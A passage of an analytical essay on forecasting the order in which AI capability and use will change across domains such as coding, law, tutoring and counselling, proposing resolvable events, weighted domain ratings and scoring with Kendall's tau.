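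It isn't obvious whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts made in 2022 on AI, climate, nuclear and biological risks. Experts in those subjects did about as well overall as superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events.

### Questions that can be settled

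Forecasting the order in which domains change requires, for each domain, an event that either happens or doesn't. The table lists one proposed event for each meaning of "changes first".

| Meaning | Event | Source | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best public model halves its December 2026 failure rate on unpublished tasks, which practitioners grade without knowing who did them | A test that an independent evaluator repeats every six months | 31 December 2027 |
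| Use | AI does the main part of the work in at least half of cases | An annual survey of workers and customers, with fixed wording | 31 December 2028 |
| Effect | US employment in the main occupation is at least 10% above or below the path officially projected in 2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Data for May 2030 |

Halving the failure rate is a fairer target than gaining a fixed number of points, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest. On FrontierCode 2.0, where the leading score in November was 49.1%, the target would be about 75%. On the simulated humanoid tasks, it would be about 80 successes in 100, up from 61. Counselling has no comparable starting figure. Clinicians would have to score today's leading chatbots soon, because the baseline can't be measured after companies withdraw those models.

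The forecasting questions must have the same form in every domain. Grace and colleagues found that researchers put human-level AI 17 years away when asked what year it would reach a given probability, but 34 years away when asked how probable it would be in a given year. The researchers also expected AI to beat people at every task by 2047 but not to be able to automate every occupation until 2116, though the two are nearly the same thing. If the question for one domain asked about tasks and the question for another asked about occupations, the wording alone could reverse the order of the two domains.

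### Separating automation from the existing trend

To separate the effect of automated research from coding's earlier lead, an evaluator can compare each domain with its own past:

relative effect = (coding's new pace / coding's old pace) / (counselling's new pace / counselling's old pace)

The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to 3.6, so the pace of progress in coding rose about 1.9-fold. If the pace in counselling rose 1.3-fold over the same period, the relative effect would be 1.5 (1.9 divided by 1.3). If it also rose 1.9-fold, the relative effect would be 1, meaning that both domains had sped up equally.

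A result above 1 could have a cause other than automation. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would favour coding even if people did all the research, so the old pace should be measured over a period when companies already used this kind of training heavily. Comparing companies would also help, because if automation is the cause, the relative effect should be larger where AI does more of the research and should grow as AI's share grows. This test requires companies to publish that share regularly, as Anthropic has begun to do.

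Conditional forecasting is an easier but weaker method. Metaculus's median forecast for total US employment in 2035 is −2.2%, or +0.7% if AI benchmarks stagnate, so its forecasters associate AI progress with a loss of about three percentage points. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel that already forecasts how AI will affect AI research. The same panel could forecast the dates of the eight capability events twice, once assuming that AI's share of research at Anthropic stays near August's 26% and once assuming that it passes 75%. The difference would reflect the panel's beliefs about automation, but it might also reflect other differences between the two scenarios, such as less funding for AI if the share stays low.

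### A forecast for eight domains

The table rates eight domains from 1 to 5, where 5 always favours early change. A 5 for data means a domain needs little new data from the real world, and a 5 for barriers means there are few obstacles to use. All the ratings are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree by a point on many of them.

| Domain | Cheap checking | Repeatable practice | Data | Commercial pull | Barriers | Capability rank | Use rank |
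|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) |
| Mathematics | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 (1–6) | 2 (2–8) |
| Office computer work | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–4) |
| Law | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 (3–7) | 6 (3–6) |
| Diagnosis | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 (4–5) | 7 (4–7) |
| Household robotics | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 (4–7) | 8 (5–8) |
| Tutoring | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 (6–7) | 5 (5–7) |
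| Counselling | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 (8) | 4 (2–8) |

The two ranks come from these scores:

capability = 0.4 × checking + 0.3 × practice + 0.2 × data + 0.1 × pull

use = 0.5 × barriers + 0.3 × capability + 0.2 × pull

Coding scores 4.8 for capability and counselling scores 1.5. The weights are judgements too, so the brackets show how far each rank moves when the weights change. Each item in a formula gets 70% of the weight in turn, and the other items share the remaining 30% equally.

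Household robotics gets 4 for checking because anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, but 1 for barriers because it needs affordable machines as well as good software. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the forecaster Yann Riviere similarly argues that replacing seven million manual workers would take a great many robots. Mathematics loses a point for barriers because mathematicians want proofs they can understand, and nobody can read 17 million lines of code. Counselling gets 5 because the rating is for a general chatbot, which anyone can open.

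The top and bottom of the capability order are stable, but the middle isn't. Coding comes first unless data counts for more than three times as much as commercial pull, which would put mathematics first. Law could rank anywhere from third to seventh, depending on whether the ease of practising on documents matters more than lawyers' disagreements about the right answer. Counselling stays last unless commercial pull gets at least three quarters of the weight, because only mathematics rates below it on anything in the capability formula. It would still be last if a good automatic grader raised its rating for checking from 1 to 3. If better simulated clients also raised its rating for practice from 2 to 4, it would tie with diagnosis for fifth place.

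Only coding keeps the same place in the use order. Counselling is fourth, but it would be second if barriers mattered most and last if capability did. A chatbot sold as licensed therapy would rate 1 for barriers instead of 5, which would put counselling last. Anyone forecasting when AI counselling will become widespread therefore needs to specify which product they mean.

### Scoring an order with Kendall's tau

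Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. It takes every pair of items and checks whether both orders put the same one first:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Suppose the forecast was A, B, C, D and the events occurred in the order A, C, B, D. Only B and C are in the wrong order, so five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, and Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect forecast scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0.

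Four items are too few for a convincing test, because a random order has a tau of 0.67 or higher one time in six. Eight domains make 28 pairs, and a random order reaches 0.5 only about 5% of the time. The capability and use orders in the table rank 21 pairs the same way and seven the opposite way, which gives a tau of exactly 0.5. A forecaster who used one order to predict the other would get a quarter of the pairs wrong.

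Some events will not have happened by the deadline, but a pair can still be scored if one of its two events has. For example, if coding has reached its event and law hasn't, coding came first. If neither event has happened, the pair can't be scored yet. With three of the eight events complete, 18 of the 28 pairs could be scored.

The same rule allows a partial score for the four tasks that researchers in 2023 expected to take longest: wiring a new house (17 years), writing a good machine-learning paper (19), proving publishable theorems (22) and solving a famous problem (27). Suppose AI has now done the two mathematical tasks, in the order forecast, but not the other two. The pair of unfinished tasks can't be scored yet, which leaves five pairs. One agrees with the forecast and four are reversed, so tau is (1 − 4)/5, or −0.6. These tasks are an unfair sample of the survey, because tasks with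 the latest forecast dates can only surprise by arriving early, and whether AI can write a good enough paper is arguable. But the example shows how badly experts can misjudge an order, even for tasks close to their own work.

Tau does not account for the length of the gaps between events, so putting two events in the wrong order lowers the score equally whether they happened a month or ten years apart. A forecaster should therefore also give each event a probability of happening by its deadline and report the Brier score. It is also useful to compare the forecast with a simpler one, such as a ranking of the domains by commercial pull alone. If the simpler forecast scores just as well, the ratings for checking and practice did not improve the forecast.

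### What would count against the checkable-first view by the end of 2027

The clearest evidence against the forecast order would be if tutoring and counselling both reached their capability events before office computer work did, and the gains also appeared in outcomes such as clients' symptoms after twelve weeks or students' scores in a supervised exam. A counselling trial that enrolled its clients by summer 2027 could report by the end of that year.

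The forecast order could also be correct while the relative effect is 1 or below. Coding would still lead, but automated research would have sped up counselling at least as much as coding, which would contradict the claim that automation favours checkable work. If AI's share of research barely grows in 2027, the result will be weak evidence for or against that claim.

A large rise in the number of people confiding in chatbots would not count, because use can grow without any gain in capability. A stall in coding scores near the top of a benchmark would not count either, because some of the remaining tasks may be impossible.

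Defenders of the checkable-first view could also explain away a contrary result. If counselling improved quickly, they could say that somebody must have built a good grader, which made counselling checkable. That might be true, but accepting such explanations would make the view impossible to refute, so they should commit to their ratings now. If they rate counselling 1 for checking in December 2026 and it overtakes office computer work within a year, their forecast was wrong, even if a new grader is the reason.
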